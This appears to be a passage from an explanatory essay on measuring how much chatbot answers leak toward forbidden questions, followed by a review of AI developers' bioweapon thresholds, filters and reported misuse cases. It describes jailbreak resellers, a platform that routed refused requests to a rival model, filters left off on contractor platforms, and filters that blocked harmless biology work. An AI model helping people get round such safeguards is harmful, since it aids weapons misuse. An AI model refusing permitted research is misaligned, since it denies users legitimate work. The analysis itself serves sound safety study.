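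Researchers who study leaks from computer systems often start from this position. *Capacity* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2020) points out that defenders cannot be sure what attackers will believe or want, and so have reason to ask for the worst leakage they might face. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) similarly argues that a good measure should assume as little as possible about the attacker, because a guarantee is void if any of its assumptions is false. Following this advice literally means putting every possible prior into Φ.

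### Including every prior

When every reader believes a stated answer, its leakage grows without limit as the reader's prior falls. If the answer leaves every reader 95 per cent sure, a reader whose prior was one in a million gains 18.9 bits, about ten times the novice's 1.83. The maximum over all priors is therefore infinite for such answers, so a provider cannot use it to choose between two models or two filters.

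This result depends on everyone believing the answer equally. Attackers who apply Bayes' rule to an answer with a k of 57, as in the four-option question, gain at most 2.93 bits whatever their prior. An attacker whose prior is one in a million ends at only 57 in a million and gains almost nothing. But the limit disappears again if the model could have given the response only when the answer was correct, because k is then infinite. An attacker who can check an answer immediately, for example by running a program to see whether it works, is close to this case.

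Averaging over the responses the attacker expects causes the opposite failure. Attackers expect to learn little about a candidate they think unlikely, as the section on accumulating answers explained, so the leakage measured this way for an attacker with prior p cannot exceed p log2(1/p). This bound peaks at about 0.53 bits, when p is about 0.37. A model that always named the correct answer would therefore meet a limit of 0.6 bits for every possible attacker, which is another reason to average over the responses the model would actually give.

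### A ratio with a finite maximum

Quantitative information flow, the field that studies how much a program's behaviour reveals about a secret, has a leakage measure that stays finite over all priors. It uses the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try, before and after seeing the program's output. The chance afterwards is averaged over the outputs the attacker expects. The leakage is the logarithm of the chance afterwards divided by the chance before.

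*Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks* (Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2009) proves that an attacker who thinks all values of the secret are equally likely always reaches the largest possible ratio. This maximum is also easy to calculate. For each possible output, we find the highest probability that any value of the secret gives it, then add up these probabilities.

To prove this, let m be the attacker's largest prior, which is also their chance of guessing correctly before seeing any output. For any output, the chance that it occurs and the attacker then guesses correctly is at most m times the highest probability that any secret gives that output. Adding over the outputs and dividing by m shows that the ratio is at most the sum of those highest probabilities, whatever the prior. When all secrets are equally likely, each has prior m, so the ratio equals this limit.

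A hint can halve four options by revealing whether the correct one is among the first two or the last two. Each of the two possible hints has a highest probability of 1, so these probabilities sum to 2 and the maximum leakage is 1 bit. The table compares three attackers, one of whom is 90 per cent sure of one option and divides the remaining 10 per cent evenly among the other three.

| Attacker's prior | Chance before | Chance after | Ratio (bits) | Difference (points) |
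|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal odds on all four options | 25% | 50% | 1 | 25 |
| Equal odds on two options, one in each half | 50% | 100% | 1 | 50 |
| 90% on one option | 90% | 93.3% | 0.05 | 3.3 |

The attacker who is 90 per cent sure expects to guess as before in most cases, because the hint will usually point to the half containing their favourite. They expect it to rule out their favourite only about one time in 15. They would then choose between the two options in the other half and be right half the time, which accounts for the extra 3.3 points.

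The ratio is finite because an attacker choosing among four options always gives their best guess at least a 25 per cent chance. An attacker who gives the correct option one chance in a million must have put nearly all their confidence in the wrong options, and so counts as well informed under this measure. The measure therefore avoids infinity by disregarding the confidently mistaken attacker, who gained the most from believing an answer under the earlier measure.

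### The worst prior for a difference

As argued earlier, the difference in an attacker's chance of success is usually a better guide to harm than the ratio. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2014) give an extreme example in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*. If the chance rises from 2^−1000 to 2^−700, the ratio is 2^300, but the attacker is still virtually certain to fail. They also warn against relying on the difference alone. Rises from 0.000001 to 0.300001 and from 0.4 to 0.7 are both gains of 0.3, but they consider the first far more significant.

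Using a difference instead of a ratio also changes which attacker is the worst case. In the table, the largest difference is for an attacker who has already narrowed four options to two, so the hint reveals which one is right. Again, a half-informed attacker gains more than a complete beginner. For hints that sort the options into K groups without error, *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries* (2015) gives the largest difference as 1 − 1/K. For two groups this is one half, which matches the 50 points in the table.

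Braun and colleagues prove that the largest difference always occurs at a prior that gives some options equal probability and the rest zero. There are finitely many such priors, so they describe the maximum as relatively easy to compute. This is true for four options, which have only 15 of these priors, but 20 options have more than a million, and each further option doubles the number. Alvim and colleagues later showed that finding the largest difference is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly as the number of options grows. A provider who wants the more useful measure may therefore have to settle for checking a chosen list of attackers.

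### Attackers with other goals

The attackers discussed so far all want the same thing. Issa and colleagues studied leaks that designers do not intend, such as the timing of encrypted keystrokes, which can help an eavesdropper guess a password. The designer may not know what the eavesdropper wants to guess. Issa and colleagues therefore define maximal leakage as the largest ratio, over everything an attacker might want to guess about the secret, of the chance of guessing correctly after seeing the leak to the chance before.

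A maximal leakage of ℓ bits means that seeing the output can multiply the chance of guessing any such thing by at most 2^ℓ. Issa and colleagues show that the figure stays the same if the attacker chooses a goal only after seeing the output, wants an approximate answer or has several guesses. It also equals the maximum over priors that Braun and colleagues found. *Optimal Additive Integer Masks for One-Guess Vulnerability under an Absolute-Moment Budget* (2026) describes it as the one-guess advantage under the worst prior on the possible options.

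The halving hint therefore has a maximal leakage of 1 bit, even for the attacker who is 90 per cent sure and gains only 0.05 bits on the original question. Suppose the four options are suppliers and the attacker wants to find one particular warehouse. The favoured supplier has 27 warehouses and the others have one each, so that all 30 are equally likely. The attacker's chance of naming the right warehouse is 1 in 30 before the hint and 1 in 15 on average after it. The chance doubles, which is a leakage of 1 bit, because the attacker was nearly sure of the supplier but still knew little about which warehouse it was.

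A limit that holds for every attacker goal also covers secrets that the designer never considered. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a user who must replace a password, chosen from A, B and C, with a different one. Someone looking over the user's shoulder rules out one letter for the new password. Because the two passwords must differ, this also raises the chance of guessing the old one from one third to one half, and the user may still have the old password on another account. Alvim and colleagues prove that a system's maximum leakage limits leaks of this kind, however the two secrets are connected. A model's reply about one subject may likewise help someone answer a forbidden question that its provider forgot to list.

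The limit assumes that attackers judge a gamble by its ordinary average payoff. Zarrabian and Sadeghi show that the maximum can be higher for attackers who average in other ways. For example, a cautious attacker might value a gamble by averaging the square roots of its payoffs and squaring the result. A one in four chance of success is then worth one sixteenth, and an even chance is worth one quarter. The halving hint makes the gamble worth four times as much to this attacker, so the hint leaks 2 bits instead of 1.

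A limit based on the worst prior can be far above the leakage to any particular attacker. Kawamoto and colleagues consider ten copies of a noisy system that share one secret with three possible values. The attacker gives these values probabilities of 0.01, 0.49 and 0.50. The true leakage is about 0.13 bits, but the limit is 4.11 bits, more than the 1.58 bits needed to identify one of three equally likely values. They lower the limit to 0.74 bits by setting aside the value with a probability of 0.01 and allowing for the resulting error.

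A more basic problem for chatbots is that a maximum over all goals counts harmless learning the same as dangerous learning. A stranger has no good reason to learn someone's password, so the designer of a password system can try to limit everything its output reveals. But people use chatbots to learn things, so a limit on leakage makes sense only after the provider has listed the forbidden questions. Maximal leakage is better suited to checking whether that list is too short than to setting the limit.

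### The most revealing response

Maximal leakage is still an average over responses, so it can hide a response that leaks much more than the others. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2022) compares two systems, each with three equally likely secrets, three possible outputs and a maximal leakage of 1 bit. In the first system, every output doubles the probability of one secret, from one third to two thirds. In the second, one of the outputs can occur with only one secret, so it reveals that secret completely. That output occurs one time in six, and the other two reveal less, which lowers the average.

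Pointwise maximal leakage applies to one response at a time. It is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the response multiplies the probability of any option, and it is also an upper bound on the gain for attackers with other goals. The fully revealing output leaks log2(3), or about 1.58 bits, while every output of the other system leaks 1 bit.

Issa and colleagues accept an output that reveals everything if its probability is low enough. This may be reasonable for a system that few people attack, but a popular chatbot holds so many conversations that rare responses occur regularly. If one response in a million gives away a dangerous answer and people ask for it ten million times, about ten of those requests will succeed.

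Taking the maximum over both responses and priors brings back the earlier difficulty. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, call this maximum the leakage capacity. It depends only on how much more likely a response is under one answer than under another. A hint with a k of 4 therefore has a capacity of 2 bits, and its leakage approaches that limit as the attacker's prior falls towards zero. If a response rules out any option, the capacity is infinite. The halving hint rules out two options, so its worst case is infinite, or 1 bit if we average over the responses.

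### When the better-informed attacker gains less

A provider might hope to avoid listing attackers by testing only the best-informed one and assuming that everyone else gains less. Data privacy researchers have studied a version of this shortcut. Differential privacy, a standard method for protecting people's records, adds random noise to published statistics so that no single record affects them much. Its guarantee holds even against someone who knows every record except one, and many people took this to mean that it also holds against anyone who knows less.

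*Impact of Prior Knowledge and Data Correlation on Privacy Leakage* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2019) shows that this is true only if the records are independent. In its example, a database contains two records, each 0 or 1, and publishes their sum with noise added. Two attackers want to know the first record, and only one of them already knows the second. Leakage here is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio between the probabilities of an output when the first record is 0 and when it is 1.

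| How the two records are related | Attacker who knows the second record | Attacker who knows neither |
|---|---|---|
| They tend to match | 1 | about 1.2 |
| They are independent | 1 | 1 |
| They tend to differ | 1 | about 0.8 |

When the records tend to match, a high sum gives the attacker who knows neither record two clues about the first. It is direct evidence that the first record is 1, and it is also evidence that the second is 1, which makes a 1 in the first more likely still. The better-informed attacker's prior already includes the second clue. If the two records always match, the uninformed attacker's leakage rises to 2, double that of the informed attacker.

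When the records tend to differ, the two clues partly cancel and the uninformed attacker gains less. Li and colleagues find no general rule for negative correlations, so the provider has to calculate each case. They also note that treating the correlated records as a single record gives a safe limit of 2 in every row of the table, but this adds more noise than necessary when the correlation is weak.

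Answers to forbidden questions are often connected, because someone who knows one step of a process can guess a good deal about the next. A reply that touches on several steps may therefore teach a novice more about any one of them than it teaches an expert. A provider that measures only what an expert learns will miss this difference.

### What harmless users lose

To show how a provider could enforce a worst-case limit, Glukhov and colleagues adapt randomised response, a technique for protecting people who answer sensitive survey questions. The model sometimes gives its normal response and otherwise returns an empty one. It answers with probability

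t = limit ÷ largest leakage

or always answers if the largest leakage is below the limit. The largest leakage is the same maximum over attackers and prompts as in the guarantee. Because an empty reply leaks nothing, answering a fraction t of the time reduces everyone's expected leakage to the same fraction.

Suppose the limit is 0.1 bits and the model gives a stated answer that leaves every reader at a probability of 0.95. The table shows how often the model may answer as the provider adds attackers with lower priors to Φ.

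| Lowest prior in Φ | Largest leakage (bits) | How often the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (experts only) | 0.07 | Always |
| 0.25 (novices) | 1.83 | 1 time in 18 |
| 0.05 (attackers with a false belief) | 4.04 | 1 time in 40 |
| 0.01 (confidently mistaken attackers) | 6.24 | 1 time in 62 |
| One in a million | 18.86 | 1 time in 189 |

The model cannot distinguish between the people asking, so it answers everyone at the same rate. Glukhov and colleagues prove that, if an empty reply is worthless to its reader, the model's usefulness falls to the same fraction t. If 10,000 people ask the question and one is an attacker, then with novices in Φ, about 9,450 people get nothing, and nearly all of them are harmless. An expert with a legitimate reason to ask goes without an answer as often as a novice does, even though answering only experts would never break the limit.

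The rule takes its maximum over all prompts, so the most dangerous prompt determines how often the model answers every other prompt to which the provider applies the rule. A provider could reduce the damage by calculating a separate rate for each prompt, which requires a reliable way to estimate the leakage, or by applying the rule only to suspicious prompts, which requires a reliable way to recognise them.

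Attackers may also lose less than these figures suggest. The limit of 0.1 bits is an average over responses, so the one novice in 18 who gets the answer gains the full 1.83 bits. An attacker who asks the same question in 18 separate conversations has an almost 64 per cent chance of getting the answer at least once, if the model decides afresh each time. If the provider instead applied the 0.1-bit limit to each response, randomised response would not help, and with novices in Φ the model could never give this answer.

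A cleverer defence might waste fewer answers, but Glukhov and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how useful any defence can be. They assume that harmless users want to learn the answer to a question of their own, and they measure usefulness by the information that the response gives them about it. For any forbidden question and any attacker in Φ, this usefulness cannot exceed the sum of three quantities:

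- the leakage limit, ε
- how uncertain the user would still be about their own question if they knew the answer to the forbidden one
- how much the response tells the attacker about answers that are permissible, such as wrong ones

The second quantity is large for someone whose question has little to do with anything forbidden, so the limit hardly matters to them. It is zero for a student who wants exactly the fact that an attacker wants, and that student can learn only ε bits plus whatever the response reveals about which answers are wrong. Since this limit holds for every attacker in Φ, adding attackers can lower it but never raise it.

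### Choosing a smaller set of attackers

Privacy researchers have also faced the problem that no useful system can protect against every possible attacker. Saeidian and colleagues retell an example by Dwork and Naor, in which a database publishes the average height of Lithuanian women. Someone who knows that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than that average can then work out her exact height. Almost any published fact could reveal a secret to somebody with the right background knowledge, so a guarantee against all such people would leave almost nothing to publish.

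One response, from Saeidian and colleagues, is to require pointwise maximal leakage to stay below a limit for every prior in a restricted set, chosen according to what is known in each application. For example, the set might include only priors that keep certain probabilities within stated bounds. A designer who can safely assume more can use a smaller set, which allows a more useful system.

Pufferfish privacy, a framework by Kifer and Machanavajjhala, is meant to let specialists in a field build a privacy definition around the prior knowledge they expect attackers to have. A later framework, Blowfish privacy, allows more useful outputs by specifying which facts about a person are secret and what constraints the data obey. Li and colleagues likewise limit their guarantee to a set of distributions and state that it does not protect against attackers whose prior beliefs fall outside that set.

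For a forbidden question, a lower limit on the prior, like the one Clarkson and colleagues set, makes the largest leakage finite. With a limit of 0.05, no response can leak more than about 4.32 bits, even if it makes every reader certain. A provider can then use the largest leakage to compare models and filters, but it has to acknowledge that an attacker with a firmer false belief could gain more.

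Saeidian and colleagues offer some reassurance about the attackers who are left out. Suppose a secret has four equally likely values, and no response has a pointwise maximal leakage above 1 bit for someone who knows they are equally likely. Each response can at most double that person's probability for any value, from 0.25 to 0.50, so no response rules out all the wrong values. This means a response can't make anyone else certain either, provided they gave every value some chance beforehand. A large leakage to someone with an unusual prior can therefore be less alarming than it looks.

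This reassurance has two weaknesses when we apply it to a model's answers. It rules out only complete certainty, and an attacker who starts at 0.90 and sees a hint with a k of 4 still reaches 0.97, which may be enough to act on. It also assumes that the secret comes from a true distribution, such as the spread of heights in a population. The answer to a chemistry question is a fixed fact, so it is less clear whose probabilities should count as the true ones.

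### High quantiles

Another compromise is to report a high quantile, a value that all but a small, stated share of cases stay below. Saeidian and colleagues define a guarantee of this kind over responses, in which the response leaks no more than ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The system that sometimes revealed its secret would meet a limit of 1 bit with δ set to one sixth, because only the fully revealing output exceeds the limit. Readers can see from a published δ how often the limit may be exceeded, which they cannot see from an average.

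They found a technical flaw in this version. If someone processes the responses further, for instance by merging some of them, the resulting system may no longer meet the same guarantee. They therefore propose a stricter version that holds after any such processing.

A provider could use the same idea for attackers. Suppose 990 out of 1,000 attackers are novices who start at 0.25, the other ten start at one in a million, and all of them believe a stated answer. The largest leakage is 18.9 bits, but 99 per cent of the attackers gain no more than 1.83 bits. If the provider used the 99 per cent figure in the randomised-response rule, the model could answer one time in 18 instead of one in 189.

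This brings back some of the guesswork about weights, but less than an average requires. The provider needs to know only whether the unusual attackers make up more or less than 1 per cent of the total, and their exact priors don't affect the figure. The figure therefore doesn't show how much the excluded attackers could gain, so the provider should also describe who they are. If the model states the answer, they are mostly people who started with very low priors. If it gives a partial hint, they could be half-informed attackers, some of whom the hint brings close to success.

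## Which attacker do AI developers assume?

AI developers mostly plan for two attackers, a novice who wants a known weapon and an expert team that wants a new one. They describe both in words, without a numerical prior. Anthropic used to design its biological safeguards mainly around the novice, and in September 2026 it explained why it no longer considered that enough.

AI developers describe the attackers they assume in their safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which dangerous abilities they will look for in a model and what they will do if they find them. Each ability has a threshold, which usually specifies the person or group the model would have to help.

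### The attackers in the thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first, CB-1, covers weapons that already exist. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, make or obtain such a weapon and use it to cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic does not specify how much money these attackers have or what they could have done without the model.

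The second threshold, CB-2, covers novel weapons, particularly those with effects that could match or exceed COVID-19's. The attacker is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from leading universities. The team lacks a top specialist, of whom Anthropic suggests there may be only hundreds in the world. A model reaches the threshold if the team could use it in place of that specialist for the whole project, from design to deployment. Anthropic's baseline is what the team could do using only the best AI models of 2023.

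Other companies divide attackers in similar ways. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a High level for models that give novices meaningful help with known threats. Its Critical level is for models that enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the whole process without human intervention. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 describes attackers by their resources. Amazon's framework of February 2025 refers to a "non-subject matter expert" who wants a weapon and, for cyber attacks, to a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking.

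| Threshold | Attacker | Weapon | Baseline in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Known | None |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Novel | Best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Known | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical | Experts, or a model working alone | Novel, or also known if the model works alone | None |
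| Google DeepMind, first level | People with low to medium resources | Any that causes severe harm | None |
| Amazon | Non-expert in the subject | Any chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Other public research and tools |

These thresholds come closest to a worst case over a small prior set. A model crosses a threshold if it gives the named group enough help, however few such people exist, so the thresholds are not averages. None of the named groups is the most capable attacker imaginable, and Anthropic writes that it focuses on teams that would be "realistic for real-world threat actors".

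The descriptions still allow attackers with very different priors. A microbiology graduate and a physics graduate who has never studied microbiology both have a basic technical background. On a question with many plausible answers, the microbiology graduate may be like the half-informed attacker described earlier, who learns far more from a partial hint than a beginner does. An assessor could therefore follow the definition of CB-1 and get very different results depending on which graduates took part.

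Experts don't always have a high prior either. The expert in the earlier examples started at 0.90 because people in the field already knew the answer. Nobody yet knows which design for a novel weapon would work, so even a leading specialist might give the right one a probability of 0.01. If a model then named that design and the specialist's probability rose to 0.95, the leakage would be about 6.2 bits. A developer that worries about new weapons therefore can't assume that experts have little left to learn.

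Anthropic's two thresholds also leave out a trained specialist who works alone on a known weapon. This person has more than a basic background but far less money than the CB-2 team. Filters meant for novices would block many of the same questions from a specialist, but tests on only the two named groups would not show how much the model helps people who fall between them.

### Why the baseline has a date

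Measured leakage depends on whether the baseline is fixed at 2023 tools or updated to include the models now available. Suppose an attacker could reach a belief of 0.25 in the correct answer with the tools of 2023, and 0.80 with rival companies' current models. If a new model raises the attacker's belief to 0.95, the leakage is 1.83 bits against the 2023 baseline and 0.24 bits against the current one.

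If the baseline moves as rivals release models, each company could report that its model adds little to what is already available, even though the attacker has gone from a guess to near certainty. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

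The fixed baseline has the opposite weakness. It measures how much AI has helped the attacker since 2023, which is more than one company could prevent by refusing to answer. If the attacker can get the rest of that help elsewhere, one company's refusal removes only the last 0.24 bits. A developer could publish both the total, to describe the danger, and the 0.24 bits, to describe what its own safeguards can change.

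### A new definition of the expert attacker

Anthropic has changed its definition of the more advanced attacker several times. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons. By its 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, the CB-2 threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, according to *CB Threat Models*, a set of outside notes on that assessment.

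Anthropic adopted the present wording in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern", according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic presented the change as a clarification rather than a substantive revision.

The new definition is more specific about the attacker's money, training and baseline, but it also requires more of the model, which must replace a specialist the team lacks. In the earlier ten-step project, for example, a model raised an expert's chance of success from 35 to 60 per cent. That is significant help, but the model would not meet the new definition if the team still had to recruit a specialist for one of the steps.

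In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The same models might have met the threshold under its old wording, so calling the change a clarification understates its effect.

However, the verdict does not determine which questions a model will answer. Anthropic has restricted help to experts without declaring that any model has reached CB-2.

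### From novices to experts

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it was worried mainly about novices. Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said the model had outperformed earlier ones at advising novices on producing biological weapons. Anthropic added stronger protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds.

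Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the company directed the safeguards on models such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 "mostly at preventing access to content that might uplift novices" in recreating known weapons. It did so because its tests had shown that these models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research.

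Anthropic writes that the evidence for its current models is no longer certain and that "we cannot make that same assurance", though it does not claim to have shown that the models give experts dangerous help. As a precaution, it released recent models, most notably Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that restrict a wide range of dual-use biology questions, whose answers could serve either medicine or weapons research.

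Anthropic supports its case with five examples of scientists using its models. It withholds their names and countries and does not claim that any of them intended harm.

In the first case, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity, and a military institute was to carry it out. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that let dozens of life scientists use AI models from countries Anthropic does not serve. The platform's developer had arranged for a competitor's model to answer requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

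In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on stronger models restricted this work to two of Anthropic's weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mainly clerical help with analysing data and planning the study.

In the third case, a customer of a reseller used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. The model supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan in about an hour. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one.

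The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, and the filters mostly did not interfere with the work. Anthropic writes that this was "by design", because it had built the filters to keep novices from learning how to make known weapons. The researchers in these cases were instead experts studying new molecules.

The cases are better evidence of who uses the models than of how much those people gain from them. Anthropic had no control group, and it chose the most notable examples. In 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it regards as adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic does not treat the cases as evidence that Claude is contributing to an imminent biological threat.

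Measuring leakage would also miss some of the help the models gave. Suppose a specialist would have chosen the same experiments anyway but needed a month to plan them. A model that produces the plan in an hour leaks almost nothing, because it barely changes the specialist's belief in the right answer, but it speeds up the project by weeks. A developer that guards against experts therefore needs to measure how much time a model saves them as well as how much they learn from it.

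Anthropic concludes that filters cannot separate good from bad uses of highly technical biology because they cannot reliably identify a user's intent. Expert attackers can describe their work as medical research, whereas an openly malicious request suggests an unsophisticated attacker. Anthropic therefore wants to offer its most advanced biological abilities only through trusted access programmes, which check users' identities and workplaces. This lets a developer judge known users individually instead of making one assumption about everyone who might ask.

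Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent because the wider restrictions had been stopping too much harmless work. Anthropic continued to bar dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

### Attackers who get past the filters

The thresholds describe what attackers know about weapons, but attackers also need to get an answer out of the model, which is a separate ability. A virologist may know nothing about jailbreaks, and a novice can buy access from a reseller who knows how to use them.

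Anthropic recommends that once a model reaches the CB-1 threshold, its developer should be able to argue convincingly that attackers would find it difficult to get round the model's safeguards reliably. Once the model reaches CB-2, this argument should also cover well-resourced and well-staffed attackers. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if its competitors do not.

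Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (October 2026) describes an automated system that tests the company's filters by finding jailbreaks. Anthropic compared the system with the combined efforts of the people it pays to find them. Its goal was to match or exceed those people, and it now considers that goal complete. Anthropic hopes that such methods will eventually keep it ahead of state-sponsored teams, but matching its own testers does not show that it has reached that point.

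The Next Web reports that Anthropic's biological filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rated its models' answers between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside companies vetted these people, and Anthropic found that many of these companies could not have screened out even a CB-1 attacker.

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the conversations for harmful biology, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Nearly all came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The incident still shows that a developer can make a sensible assumption about who the attacker is and then apply its safeguards to only some of the people who fit it. Anthropic acknowledged that its previous risk report had not considered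 these platforms.

### Vague wording

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. The companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them.

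These scores apply to written commitments, and a company may do more or less in practice. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they calculate that a company could reach 54 per cent just by adopting the best existing practice among the 12 companies on each criterion, so the state of the science does not explain all the vagueness.

Anthropic says in its policy that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It now prefers to require a strong argument for safety because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid. It concedes that companies may disagree about what counts as a good argument.

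That reply is more convincing for tests and controls than for attackers. Tests can become outdated within months, but a company could state today whether its novice has studied microbiology, has a laboratory or can use rival models. Public warnings can be even vaguer. Anthropic warned in its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public that its models could give "meaningful assistance to malicious actors" seeking dangerous weapons, according to *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The quoted passage does not distinguish between novices and experts.

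### Tests that may not match the attacker

The judgement that a model is below CB-2 depends heavily on a few people. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic may have consulted fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Outside reviewers of the public evidence still agreed that the model had probably not crossed the threshold.

The reviewers also questioned whether one automated test, which involved designing RNA sequences, had shown the model's full ability. The model could use tools for two hours and process up to a million tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. That many tokens would cost about $50 at the price of a related model, Fable 5.1. The reviewers estimated that the human participants had received two to ten times as many resources. The gap is far wider for the attacker in the threshold, a team with millions of dollars that could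 run the model for much longer and try many more designs.

Earlier tests for novices had similar problems. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed the biological tests of eight developers. Many were question sets on which models already scored close to the maximum. A low score on such a test is reassuring, but a high one is hard to interpret because the questions leave out much of what an attacker would need to do, such as handling materials and getting access to a laboratory. The laboratory trials described earlier have since tested some of these skills.

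Ho and Berg also found that companies published too little for others to check their conclusions. In a planning trial for Claude Opus 4, for example, Anthropic set one warning level at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25 per cent, so the warning level would be 125 per cent. No model could have reached that level if scores were capped at 100 per cent, but Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores.

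Even so, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its safeguards in 2025. The tests neither showed nor ruled out that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. Anthropic used the same reasoning about experts in 2026, so its restrictions are weak evidence of what the models can do.

### Outside checks

A company has a conflict of interest when it picks its own attacker, tests its own model and judges the result. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 were particularly concerned that Anthropic had reported no third-party assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although it had arranged outside reviews of other risks. They recommended that every major release receive an assessment like the one SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, made of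 a recent Anthropic risk report.

Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers would see almost all of a risk report, including parts hidden from the public, and would publish any disagreement with its main claims. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has been able to request a review. It had not requested one by the time of the August report, according to The Next Web.

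At least one outsider, Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks, reviewed the September report before publication. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes him calling its findings "chilling". However, the report presents only selected cases, so readers can't check what the company left out or measure how much the model helped.

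Better checks on the evidence would not settle who should choose which attacker to assume. In *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story published by WDBO, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun objects that AI companies have to make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. Anthropic partly agrees, writing in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

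## How can a chosen prior be justified?

A provider can defend a prior by stating what the attacker could have learned without the provider's model, estimating that as well as it can, and showing whether a different estimate would change its decision. No single method of estimating a prior is reliable, but the likely direction of the error is often clear, and a rough range may be enough to make the decision.

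### What counts as already known

An attacker's prior could be what they believe from memory alone, after searching the internet, or after also asking other AI models. Other models matter more each year, partly because some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with suitable computers can run such an open-weight model, whereas people can use a closed model only through services that its developer controls.

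Suppose a novice faces the earlier four-option question, and a stated answer leaves them 95 per cent sure. The priors in this table are invented.

| What the novice uses beforehand | Prior | Leakage from the stated answer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 0.25 | 1.83 |
| The internet | 0.40 | 1.19 |
| The internet and an open-weight model | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Each figure is correct for a different comparison. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) consider the marginal risk of open-weight models, meaning the risk they add beyond a baseline such as existing technology or closed models. In one of their examples, one group found that open-weight models can give accurate information about viruses that could cause pandemics, and another pointed out that the same information is on the internet. The two groups seem to disagree, but both can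 be right because only the second compared the models with a baseline.

To prevent such misunderstandings, Kapoor and colleagues propose that every study of misuse cover six points:

- the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have
- the risk that already exists without open-weight models
- the defences that already exist
- the evidence that the models add to the risk
- how easily new defences could deal with the addition
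- the uncertainties and assumptions

They checked seven earlier studies, on subjects from email fraud to biological weapons, and found six incomplete. They stress that an incomplete study may still be sound, but it cannot show by itself that the models have made society less safe. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with such baselines.

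The right baseline depends on the decision. For a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, Kapoor and colleagues suggest comparing publication with offering the same model through a restricted service. The developer also has to examine how well the restrictions work, since people can often get round them. A provider deciding whether its model should answer a question has to consider what the attacker would have if the model refused.

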